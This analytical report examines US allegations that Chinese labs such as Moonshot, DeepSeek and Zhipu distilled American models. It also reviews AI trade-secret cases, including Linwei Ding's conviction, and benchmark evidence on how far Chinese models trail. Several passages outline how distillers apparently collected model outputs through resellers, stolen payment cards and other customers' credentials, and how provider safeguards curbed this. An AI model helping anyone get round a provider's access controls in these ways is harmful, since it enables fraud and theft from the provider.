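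Supervised fine-tuning is much quicker. On the same assumptions, training K3 on 10 billion tokens of Fable's answers would take 1,000 H100s about four hours. Moonshot could also have collected the tokens quickly. Anthropic's May-to-July figure for Moonshot works out at 250,000 exchanges a day. If Moonshot had sent Fable that many requests, at 10,000 tokens each, it would have collected 10 billion tokens in four days. It could then have used the answers to start the model on difficult tasks before the last rounds of reinforcement learning. SiliconANGLE's *China’s Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3* (2026) reported that the company did not plan to publish the weights until 27 July, which might have given it a little more time after the announcement.

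The agencies' claim is therefore possible if it refers to post-training. The better reason to doubt it is that Anthropic reported the same month that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or the more restricted Mythos models. The case in which Anthropic discusses Fable is Zhipu's failed attempt to improve its models' hacking skills. Moonshot's relayed requests went overwhelmingly to Opus, an older line of Claude models.

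Both accounts could be true. Moonshot could have bought Fable's answers from a reseller, and Anthropic might have seen the requests without connecting them to Moonshot. The agencies may also know things that Anthropic doesn't, or Anthropic may have left out a case at their request. But Anthropic is best placed to see who uses Fable, and it had a strong reason to publicise a theft that produced a celebrated rival. Until someone explains the difference, the claim that Fable helped to train K3 is less well supported than the general claim that Moonshot distilled Claude.

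### What Beijing knew

The agencies say the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". American intelligence analysts conventionally use "likely" for a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. If the agencies followed that convention, they allow a substantial chance that Beijing did not know. Even if Beijing knew that Chinese companies were breaking a foreign company's rules, it may not have ordered, funded or approved of the campaigns.

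Beijing has certainly been aware of the copying, in a loose sense, since 2026, because American officials raised it with Chinese regulators in Chengdu that July, Reuters found. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no specific promises. According to one of Reuters' sources, Chinese developers have also asked the industry ministry where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins. They would not need to ask if the ministry were directing the collection.

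Chinese policy encourages distillation in general. In January, eight government agencies included support for distillation in a package of measures for AI in manufacturing, and Shanghai and Shenzhen have promoted techniques that save compute. Reuters found no instruction to distil American models, and a factory could follow the policy by distilling Chinese models such as Qwen or DeepSeek.

The best evidence against close state control comes from Anthropic. Among the requests that Moonshot relayed to Claude, Anthropic found footage from surveillance cameras outside military sites in Chengdu, uploaded by someone probably affiliated with the Chinese military. It also found working passwords from several major Chinese companies. DeepSeek relayed the work of engineers building a police system that checks people's movements against their records. A security service running these campaigns would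 be unlikely to let them send such material to an American company. The Chinese security services may have known that the laboratories were distilling Claude, but they probably didn't know, or couldn't control, how the laboratories were doing it.

China's Commerce Ministry answered the advisory the next day. It called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Global Times). Engadget reported that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models. His admission supports the claim that developers everywhere learn from their rivals' models, but it doesn't answer the allegations about false identities and stolen credentials.

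### Theft, or breach of contract

Distillation is not illegal in itself, Reuters notes. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms forbid it without permission. A customer who ignores these terms breaks a contract. The AI company can close the account and sue for damages, but it would have trouble collecting them in China. It may also have no contract with a developer that bought the transcripts from a reseller.

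Copyright is poorly suited to stopping this copying because American law protects works by human authors, and a model's answers generally have none. Providers also tend to give customers whatever rights exist in the answers, since businesses would otherwise be reluctant to use them. AI companies are also in an awkward position to complain about copying. Fortune (2026) contrasted Anthropic's accusations with its agreement to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case against it.

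A trade secret claim looks stronger but would still be difficult. The owner has to show that it kept the information secret and that the other side got it by improper means. American law allows people to buy a product and work out how it was made, and anyone can buy Claude's answers. But deception counts as improper means. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a program to collect insurance quotes in bulk could misappropriate a trade secret, even though the public could look up the quotes one at a time. A provider could argue the same about millions of answers obtained under false names. Its case would be strongest for the hidden reasoning, which it never offered to sell.

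Some of the conduct around distillation is ordinary fraud and theft. Anthropic says that resellers pay with stolen cards and log in with real customers' credentials. To hold a Chinese laboratory responsible, a prosecutor would have to show that it took part or knew where its access came from, and buying from a cheap reseller does not prove that by itself.

Osmonbekov notes that export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale. This is why the sponsors of H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Attacks Act, want a separate list of offenders. The Act would let the government punish a company based on the government's own findings, without having to persuade a court that distillation is theft. The quality of those findings would then matter a great deal, and an advisory that describes DeepSeek as copying models before their release raises doubts about it.

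## Evidence of espionage and insider theft

There is much less public evidence of spies or insiders stealing weights or secret methods than of distillation. In the best-documented AI case, the stolen material concerned computing infrastructure rather than a model, and prosecutors could not tie the theft to the Chinese state.

### The record on model weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. It mentioned other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. The best-known American accusations since then, from NSTM-4 in April to the joint advisory in September, concern models' answers rather than their weights.

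Weights have leaked, however. In early 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online after Meta shared them with approved researchers. A year later the French developer Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. Outsiders learned of both leaks because the leakers published the files, which an intelligence service would have no reason to do.

A victim may also notice a breach and keep quiet. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their technology. OpenAI told its employees that April but not the public or the FBI, because its executives believed the hacker was a private individual. The New York Times' *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets* made the breach public in July 2024 (Metz, 2024). The law does not always require companies to disclose such breaches. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires developers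 to report a theft of weights to the state only if it leads to death or injury.

If victims noticed half of all thefts of weights and disclosed half of those they noticed, three in four thefts would stay hidden. Someone who initially put the chance of a single theft at 20 per cent should then lower it only to about 16 per cent after hearing of none. But if there had been ten separate thefts, the chance that all of them stayed hidden would be about 6 per cent. The lack of public reports is therefore weak evidence against one successful theft and fairly good evidence against many. It would be weaker evidence against many if one agency had carried them all out by a method that no victim could detect.

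### What Linwei Ding copied

Linwei Ding, whose start-up the State Department sanctioned in October 2026, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on the software that lets large groups of chips train AI models. According to The Wire China, he pasted text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the Notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal account. He moved 1,255 documents this way, about 14,000 pages, between May 2022 and spring 2023. Prosecutors argued that 105 of them contained trade secrets.

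According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, the secrets described Google's AI chips (TPUs), its systems of graphics chips, a network card that moves data between machines, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They did not include any model's weights. The department's indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), lists design specifications for two generations of TPU.

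Like other stolen methods, the software is useful only to someone with chips to run it on, and a TPU design is of little use without a factory that can make it. Ding had trouble selling his experience in China. A recruiter told him that one company worried Google's engineers might not adapt elsewhere, because Google had built most of its systems itself. The investment firm Sinovation Ventures turned down his first Chinese venture, Rongshu, because the pitch left out too many technical details. Rongshu's plan for a supercomputer still involved acquiring many chips, preferably Nvidia's.

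Steve Novak, an expert witness, found it "very implausible" that anyone could replicate Google's system, or parts of it, from the 105 documents. Ding's defence called him, but his opinion fits what happened to other stolen designs when the thief lacked the people who had made them work. Ding's lawyers said his start-up, Zhisuan, no longer operates, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

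### How Google found out

Google's monitoring software missed the main theft for more than a year because pasting the text into Notes had stripped out the labels it looked for. In early December 2023 the company noticed a later upload of 66 files, and an investigator called Ding, who was secretly in China. Ding said he had no plans to leave Google and signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and the investigator closed the case.

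Meanwhile, an intern was scanning Ding's badge at his office in California. The indictment describes a Google safeguard that raises an alert when an employee's badge and laptop appear in different places, but Google did not catch the mismatch.

At the end of December an outsider, not publicly identified, told Google that Ding had presented himself as the head of a start-up at an investor event in Beijing. Google then checked his records, found the earlier uploads and called the FBI. Agents searched his house on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket. He might have left with the files unnoticed if he had not advertised his connection to Google on stage, which is another reason not to infer much from the lack of known thefts.

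### What the jury had to decide

Prosecutors charged Ding with two kinds of crime under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. For theft of trade secrets, they had to prove that he took the secrets to benefit someone other than Google, knowing that this would harm Google. For economic espionage, they also had to prove that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled before the trial that they did not have to prove that a foreign government had sponsored the theft, Courthouse News reported.

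At the trial in January 2026, prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the documents to anyone or opened them after uploading them. The closest they came to showing a disclosure was a video he made for the investment firm MiraclePlus, in which, they said, he presented Google's technology as his own. To show that he meant to help China, they relied on his application to a Shanghai talent programme and his plans to work with two organisations controlled by the Chinese government. The jury deliberated for three hours and convicted him on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

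Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on 20 August Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions and let the other seven stand. The prosecution's problem was that it had told the jury Ding stole the secrets between May 2022 and April 2023, but the evidence of his interest in state partners came from autumn 2023. At a hearing in June, described in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, Chhabria said it was very hard to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October. Prosecutors answered that Ding could have had the whole plan in mind from the start, and pointed out that he had downloaded the files to his own laptop in December 2023, after he had begun courting state organisations. Chhabria replied that they had never presented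 that download to the jury as a theft.

The acquittal therefore leaves open whether Ding hoped to help the Chinese state. He sought state money for his start-up, so The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* is too simple when it connects him with Chinese companies rather than with the state. In November 2023, after he had copied the files, Ding wrote to the head of MiraclePlus that Lingang Group, a state-owned enterprise in Shanghai, would invest 10 million yuan in the start-up and provide it with compute if MiraclePlus took part. But nothing in these messages suggests that an official told him what to copy.

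Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison. The usual range is zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding*. Ding must also pay over $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine. Mint gives the fine as $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives it as $2,500. The judge called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort", though twelve days earlier he had described it as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing against his conviction.

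Engineers also steal from AI projects for American rivals. Anthony Levandowski took files from Google's self-driving car programme before he went to work for Uber. The judge who sentenced him to 18 months in prison called the theft "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen", according to the U.S. Department of Justice. President Trump later pardoned him.

### Where the link to the state failed

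The most prominent case about memory chips also ended without a conviction for the Chinese company. In 2018 the Justice Department accused Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed Chinese chipmaker, of conspiring with the Taiwanese company UMC to steal designs from the American company Micron. UMC pleaded guilty to a trade secret offence in 2020 and agreed to a $60 million fine. Jinhua went to a non-jury trial, and the judge acquitted it in February 2024 for lack of evidence. By then Jinhua had spent more than five years on the Entity List, which had cut it off from the American equipment it needed.

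Prosecutors accused Pangang, a state-owned Chinese group, of stealing DuPont's method for making a white pigment. In 2014 a jury convicted Walter Liew, an American consultant, of selling the method to Pangang companies. The case against Pangang itself was the first under the Economic Espionage Act against an enterprise owned by the Chinese government. The Justice Department dropped it in the middle of the trial and can't bring the charges again, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*.

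In each of these cases prosecutors convicted somebody of theft but failed to convict the Chinese organisation, or to prove a link to the Chinese government. One reason is that evidence about the thief is usually in the United States, while evidence about who wanted the secrets is in China.

Prosecutors have proved Chinese state involvement in a case outside AI. In 2021 an American jury convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, of plotting to steal jet-engine technology from GE Aviation. Belgian police had arrested him in 2018 when he travelled to meet a GE engineer. The ministry therefore does run operations to steal American industrial technology, which makes an operation against an AI company more plausible but doesn't show that one has taken place.

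### The spying allegation at Megaspeed

The New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies believed a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, was an asset of Chinese intelligence. The Independent Singapore's *Chinese executive from Singapore-based company targeted Nvidia head Jensen Huang, report says* dates the report to 29 October 2026. According to Outlook India's *Jensen Huang Row*, officials thought China's Ministry of State Security had recruited her to gather information about Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and perhaps to influence Nvidia's position on selling chips to China.

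A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson called the allegation "purely unsubstantiated and directed at smearing China", Global Times reported. Nvidia said customers like Megaspeed receive ordinary business information and no sensitive trade secrets. Megaspeed says the executive left in August 2025, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia’s China loophole*.

The public evidence shows a business relationship. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China* reports that trade records indicate Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment containing Nvidia technology between June 2024 and February 2026. Photographs from 2024 and 2025 also show the executive and Huang together in Taipei with other business people. Any large customer might seek such meetings, as might a spy. The claim that she worked for Chinese intelligence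 rests on unnamed officials and unpublished government intelligence. Financial Express' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls Megaspeed ties ‘Normal’ after spy allegations* says it is unclear which agency watched her or what she may have told Beijing.

Later events did not settle the matter. Nvidia's board and the FBI opened inquiries, and Huang resigned in mid-November. The board reinstated him on 23 November and said that his return posed no risk to national security. That decision concerned only Huang, and American officials did not believe he had known of any spying. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang may have been the target*, President Trump had heard about the intelligence and chosen not to act. The report attributes this to his wish to protect Nvidia's sales and avoid antagonising China, though he might have found the intelligence unconvincing.

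If the allegation is true, it would be the clearest sign so far that a Chinese intelligence service is working inside the AI industry. The service's apparent aim would have been to learn about advanced chips and help Chinese companies get them, rather than to steal a model. One would expect that aim from a country whose main shortage is compute.

### Standards of proof

Different institutions made these accusations, and each had to meet a different standard.

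| Kind of claim | Who has to be convinced | Standard | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal conviction | A jury and, if the defendant challenges the verdict, a judge | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | Ding's theft of trade secrets |
| Entity List | A committee of government agencies | Reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that the company is involved in harmful activity or poses a significant risk of it | Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary |
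| Intelligence judgement | The agency's own analysts and reviewers | No minimum, but analysts should state how probable the claim is and how good the evidence is | Beijing's awareness of distillation |
| Company statement | The company's investigators and lawyers | None fixed | Anthropic's counts of exchanges |
| Press report from unnamed officials | Reporters and editors | None fixed, though good newspapers look for more than one source | The Megaspeed allegation |

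A strict standard prevents many false convictions, but it leaves many real thefts unproven. An intelligence agency may know more than a jury because it can use intercepted messages that it would never reveal in court. But the accused cannot question that evidence. In court, Ding's lawyers could cross-examine Google's staff, call their own expert and ask the judge to review the verdict, and the review changed the result.

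Dozens of outlets carried the Megaspeed allegation, but most were summarising the New York Times report, so their coverage adds little evidence to it.

On the intelligence agencies' scale, "unlikely" means a probability of 20 to 45 per cent, "likely" 55 to 80, "very likely" 80 to 95 and "almost certain" 95 to 99. Press accounts of the Megaspeed intelligence use the word "concluded", which is not on the scale and could mean any of the higher levels.

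Analysts separately rate their confidence in a judgement as low, moderate or high, based on the quality of the evidence and reasoning. When an agency judges something likely with low confidence, the evidence points that way but is thin enough that one new report could change the judgement. High-confidence judgements can also be wrong, as in 2002, when the agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes.

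An accusation also becomes less likely to be true when it depends on several steps. If there is a 70 per cent chance that a company stole something and, if it did, a 70 per cent chance that the government ordered the theft, the chance of a theft on government orders is 49 per cent. A reader who remembers both steps only as "likely" will overestimate that chance.

### Losses and case counts

Officials often cite figures for Chinese theft that are much larger than any of these cases could account for. The FBI has said that counterfeit goods, pirated software and stolen trade secrets cost the American economy $225 billion to $600 billion a year. The range comes from a 2017 update by the Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property, a private group led by a former intelligence chief and a former ambassador to China.

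Trade secret theft accounts for $180 billion to $540 billion of that total. The commission calculated this range as 1 to 3 per cent of American economic output, a proportion taken from a 2014 study by the accounting firm PwC and the non-profit group CREATe.org. The study based the proportion on comparisons with other hidden activities, such as tax evasion, corruption and drug trafficking, rather than on a count of thefts. The estimate covers thieves of every nationality, including American competitors. It gives a rough idea of how large the problem might be, but not of how much China takes, and it contains no information about AI.

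In January 2022, FBI director Christopher Wray said the bureau had over 2,000 open investigations into Chinese government attempts to steal information or technology, and was opening a new one about every 12 hours, which is about 730 a year. But an investigation begins with a suspicion, and the number of investigations grows when the bureau assigns more agents to the subject, even if the amount of theft stays the same.

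Far fewer cases reach a court. In 2018 the Justice Department started the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic espionage. MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases and about 150 defendants in its first three years (Guo, Aloe and Hao, 2021, *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess*). Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, and many of the others concerned researchers who had not disclosed Chinese funding or jobs. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted. The rate was low partly because some cases were still in progress and some defendants were in China, beyond the reach of American courts. The Biden administration ended the programme in 2022 after several prosecutions of academics collapsed.

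### Who gets charged

The law professor Andrew Kim studied a sample of 136 cases under the Act, with 187 defendants, in *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (2018). People with Chinese names made up 17 per cent of the defendants until 2008 and 52 per cent from 2009 to 2015. The share may have risen because Chinese theft increased or because investigators began to look harder for it.

Kim's figures on how the cases ended are more worrying. About 21 per cent of defendants with Chinese names were never convicted of espionage or another serious crime, compared with 11 per cent of those with Western names. This suggests that prosecutors charged Chinese defendants on weaker evidence, though the groups were small and chance may explain part of the difference. Convicted defendants with Chinese names also received longer sentences, averaging 25 months compared with 11 for those with Western names. Some may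 have received longer sentences because their crimes were more serious, since the law punishes theft for a foreign government more heavily.

Xi Xiaoxing, a physicist at Temple University, was one of the people wrongly accused. FBI agents arrested him at gunpoint in May 2015 for allegedly sending Chinese colleagues a design he had promised to keep secret, for a device called a pocket heater. Other physicists examined the diagrams in his emails and found they showed a different device. Prosecutors dropped the charges four months later. Similar mistakes could easily happen in AI, where an investigator has to tell a secret method from one that researchers have already published.

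Chhabria had doubts of this kind about the Ding case. In April 2025 he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought it if another country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He later rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury, and he upheld the theft convictions. Prosecutors may have been quicker to pursue Ding because of the connection to China, but Google's records of his uploads are good evidence of the theft.

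## How much of China's progress the copying explains

Chinese developers have perhaps a tenth of their American rivals' compute, yet their best models trail by months rather than years. The earlier estimates make this less surprising, since they put a developer with a tenth of the leader's chips and equally good methods about 5 to 12 months behind. Most measured lags fall within that range or slightly below it. It is harder to explain how Chinese laboratories came to have methods and training data about as good as the American ones, but copying is one possible explanation.

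### The latest measurements

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability score. For each day since 2023, it measured how long ago the best American model had last scored no higher than the best Chinese model did that day, counting differences of up to one point as ties. The lag averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4. By December 2025, when the data end, no Chinese model had passed o3, which OpenAI released that April.

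Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026, open-weight models, the best of which were Chinese, trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. These two figures seem inconsistent, because Epoch AI also says the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an 8-point rise would take about seven months.

The explanation is probably how the lag is measured. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 matched GPT-5 eight months after OpenAI released it, but no American model clearly beat K2.6's score until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Measured from that release, K2.6 was only five months behind.

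The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, which Zhipu released in June, performed about as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that in tests of hacking ability, GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old Claude model on 70 short tasks and one almost seven months old on longer simulated attacks. In 2025 the institute had measured lags of 6 to 10 months. It warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results.

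| Evaluator | Models compared with the American or closed frontier | Abilities | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | General | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, early 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | 6 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |

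Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July, came even closer on general tests. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), a report by an American think tank, gives it 158 points on Epoch AI's index, against 163 for Anthropic's Fable 5. At 14 points a year, the five-point gap equals about four months of progress.

### What the benchmarks miss

V4 Pro was about two months behind the frontier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but eight months behind on CAISI's. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, and two of them used problems that were not public. In software engineering, V4 Pro scored 74 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a public test, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79. But on CAISI's private test, in which models rewrite programs in another language, they scored 44 and 60.

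Similarly, Zhipu placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on the private test. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for K3, which beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Fable 5 on 12. The developers' results alone would suggest that Chinese laboratories had nearly caught up.

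Some tests have also become too easy to reveal a gap. V4 Pro, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 all scored at least 92 per cent on each of CAISI's three mathematics tests. Even where scores do differ, a small difference can represent months of progress. Stanford found that the gap had effectively closed, based on a 2.7 per cent difference between the top models, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). K3 scores only 3 per cent below Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index, but American developers recently took about four months to make that much progress.

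The scores are uncertain. Epoch AI gives K2.6 a range of 148 to 159, which corresponds to over nine months of progress at the frontier. Much of this uncertainty probably affects American models in the same way, so the lag is better known than either score, but a change of a month or two in the lag means little. Most of these comparisons also leave out unreleased models. American laboratories are known to have some, and Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, thinks Chinese ones may too. He told Axios (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*) that it would be "arrogant and foolish" to assume otherwise.

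### The dispute over causes

In November a US official familiar with the talks in Chengdu told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said distillation was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design, according to Khaleej Times' version of the report. All three spoke anonymously. The official gave no measurement to support the government's belief, and the other two may want to defend the developers' work.

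The timing is some evidence against the official's view. The American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025, according to SCSP's approximate readings of an Epoch AI chart. American agencies date the distillation campaigns from "at least late 2024", so most of the narrowing came before them, and the gap widened during their first year. The leading models had also improved slowly, by only 4 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, so Chinese developers had time to catch up, whether or not they copied.

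But Chinese developers may have trained on GPT-4's answers in 2023 and 2024 without anyone noticing. And the gap shrank again, from about 9 points to 5, between November 2025 and K3's release, a period that includes the months in which Anthropic reported the largest campaigns. The official's claim is more plausible for 2026 than for the whole period. SCSP, which wants stronger measures against distillation, acknowledges that "convergence does not establish causation" and that Chinese engineers have made real advances.

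Besides copying, the main explanations for China's progress are original engineering and published research. Chinese researchers can read the same papers as everyone else, and some trained in America. Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and interned at Google Brain and Meta, while DeepSeek's founder reportedly preferred to recruit researchers trained in China. Rostoum of CEPA concludes from the two companies' success that Chinese researchers are simply talented. They surely are, but skilled researchers also get more out of a teacher model's answers, so their talent doesn't show how much they distilled.

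Zhipu says a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 model match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters, The Business Times reports. If independent tests confirm this, the design would save a great deal of compute. A developer could not have learned it just by collecting another model's answers.

### Kimi K3

All of these explanations have some support for K3. Moonshot told Chinese media that the model improved because of changes to its architecture, and denied that distillation was responsible, according to VOA. The model is also nearly three times as large as K2.6, which should make it better. But a new architecture mainly helps in pre-training, and distillation mainly helps afterwards, so both could have contributed. Moonshot's denial is hard to believe if it means that Claude's answers contributed nothing, given the transcripts that Anthropic says the company extracted for training.

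The Insider's Russian report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* adds that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, tested how K3 identifies itself. The model called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers. This is better evidence than a single screenshot, though training on public transcripts could still explain the result.

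Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reports that the White House accused Moonshot of misusing Nvidia chips as well as Anthropic's Fable. According to The Insider, Kratsios said that the company had acquired servers with GB300 chips, which the US does not allow it to buy, and had used more of them in Thailand. This part of the accusation weakens the case for distillation as the main cause of Moonshot's success, because if the company had many of Nvidia's best chips, it was less short of compute than people assumed. Even so, it suspended new registrations a few days after the launch because it lacked capacity.

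K3's weaknesses might also indicate how Moonshot trained it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test with 41 real flaws from the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious kind of attack, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this result is consistent with distillation. Anthropic blocks advanced questions about hacking, so a model trained on Claude's answers would lack examples of this skill.

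GLM-5.2 doesn't fit this pattern. American agencies also accuse its developer, Zhipu, of distillation, yet CAISI found the model about four months behind the leading American models in hacking and six months behind overall. K3 could be far behind in hacking simply because American models had just made some of their largest ever advances in it. K3's developer, Moonshot, may also have put little effort into hacking.

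### How much is left to explain

Tuning to benchmarks can explain some of the apparent progress. A developer can train on problems like those in a public test, or publish only its model's best results. DeepSeek's results made V4 Pro look six months closer to the frontier than CAISI's did, though the difference may not be entirely deliberate. Distillation can also produce strong public scores and weak private ones, so this pattern is not enough to distinguish it from benchmark tuning.

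Two entries in Epoch AI's table give a rough idea of how much compute these explanations have to account for. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its speculative figure for GPT-5, released six months earlier, is 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 11 times as much. K2.5 scored less than 2 points lower. If methods everywhere became three to ten times as efficient each year, the six months would account for a factor of 1.7 to 3, and the lower score for perhaps another 1.5. Moonshot would then have needed between a fifth and half of the compute one would expect.

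Distillation could account for all of that if it cuts the compute a developer needs several-fold, as Epoch AI tentatively guesses from the laboratory measurements. Better engineering or tuning could also account for it, and most of it might disappear if the estimate for GPT-5 is wrong. Distillation is probably one of the larger contributors to the 2026 models, but nobody has published evidence that it contributed more than everything else combined.

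### The delays of November 2026

In autumn 2026 American companies made distillation harder, and the US government then restricted Chinese access to chips abroad. If Chinese progress depended on distillation or on those chips, it should have slowed.

Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so, two people familiar with the matter said, according to The Business Times. The model has roughly 3 trillion parameters. One of the two said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason for the delay. Zhipu had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the same person said that new limits on computing could push the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

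For Moonshot, Reuters had only the company's forecast that the time between its releases would at least double if it lost all access to overseas computing power. Moonshot had not lost that access in November, and the forecast was not about distillation.

Kyle Chan's distinction implies that blocking distillation should soon hurt intermediate releases, which improve an existing model, while losing compute should hurt the next flagship models. He also told VOA that he expects Chinese models to fall further behind the leading American ones in the near term.

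Zhipu's releases were close to the reverse of the first half of his prediction. The intermediate model, GLM-5.4, came out on 23 November, and the flagship was late. That could mean Zhipu had enough data for post-training after all. But outsiders don't know when Zhipu planned to release GLM-5.4, so it may have been late too. Zhipu could also have collected the answers before the safeguards improved, or rushed out a smaller model because the large one wasn't ready. A flagship also needs post-training, and developers often run into ordinary technical trouble when they train a much larger model than before.

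The chip rule can hardly have caused the delay Reuters described, because it had been in force for only a week and data centres already serving Chinese customers had until February to get a licence. Some of them may have cut back early. Both measures will now affect Zhipu, so a future late release could be due to either.

It is also unclear how much distillation the safeguards stopped. The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* reports that Anthropic said in October the safeguards had cut the data distillers collected from Claude by about 90 to 99 per cent. But Anthropic can count only the collection it detects, and distillers could turn to other companies' models. The technology publication The Information reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and an update to DeepSeek's V4, both released in October, had relied heavily on answers from OpenAI's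 GPT-6 Astra.

According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026), sources said that Anthropic's measures had pushed the Chinese laboratories towards OpenAI, whose defences were looser. Nobody has published technical evidence for this. If it is true, the laboratories kept copying but switched to OpenAI's models, so their progress in October is little evidence of how they would do without an American model to copy.

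All the accounts of the delay come from unnamed sources. A company that is behind schedule may prefer to blame American restrictions rather than its own engineers, and American companies want people to believe their safeguards work. One late model and one conditional forecast are not enough evidence to establish what caused two years of progress.

### A better test

A laboratory could test how much American models' answers help by making several copies of one pre-trained model and giving each the same compute for post-training. One copy would train on an American model's answers, a second on a Chinese open-weight model's answers, and a third on the laboratory's own data. The second and third copies are needed because a laboratory that lost access to Claude would use something else. The researchers would then compare the copies on private tests and repeat the training several times to see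 how much the results vary by chance.

Such an experiment is affordable with a small model, but the results might not hold for a large one. The Chinese companies that could run it at full scale have no reason to publish what they find.

Outsiders could instead compare the lags before and after the safeguards, but they would need many models. If losing access to American answers set Chinese developers back three months, their scores would fall by only about 3.5 points relative to the frontier, well within Epoch AI's range for a single model. Outsiders would also have to allow for the timing of American releases, because the measured lag shrinks when an American company postpones a model.

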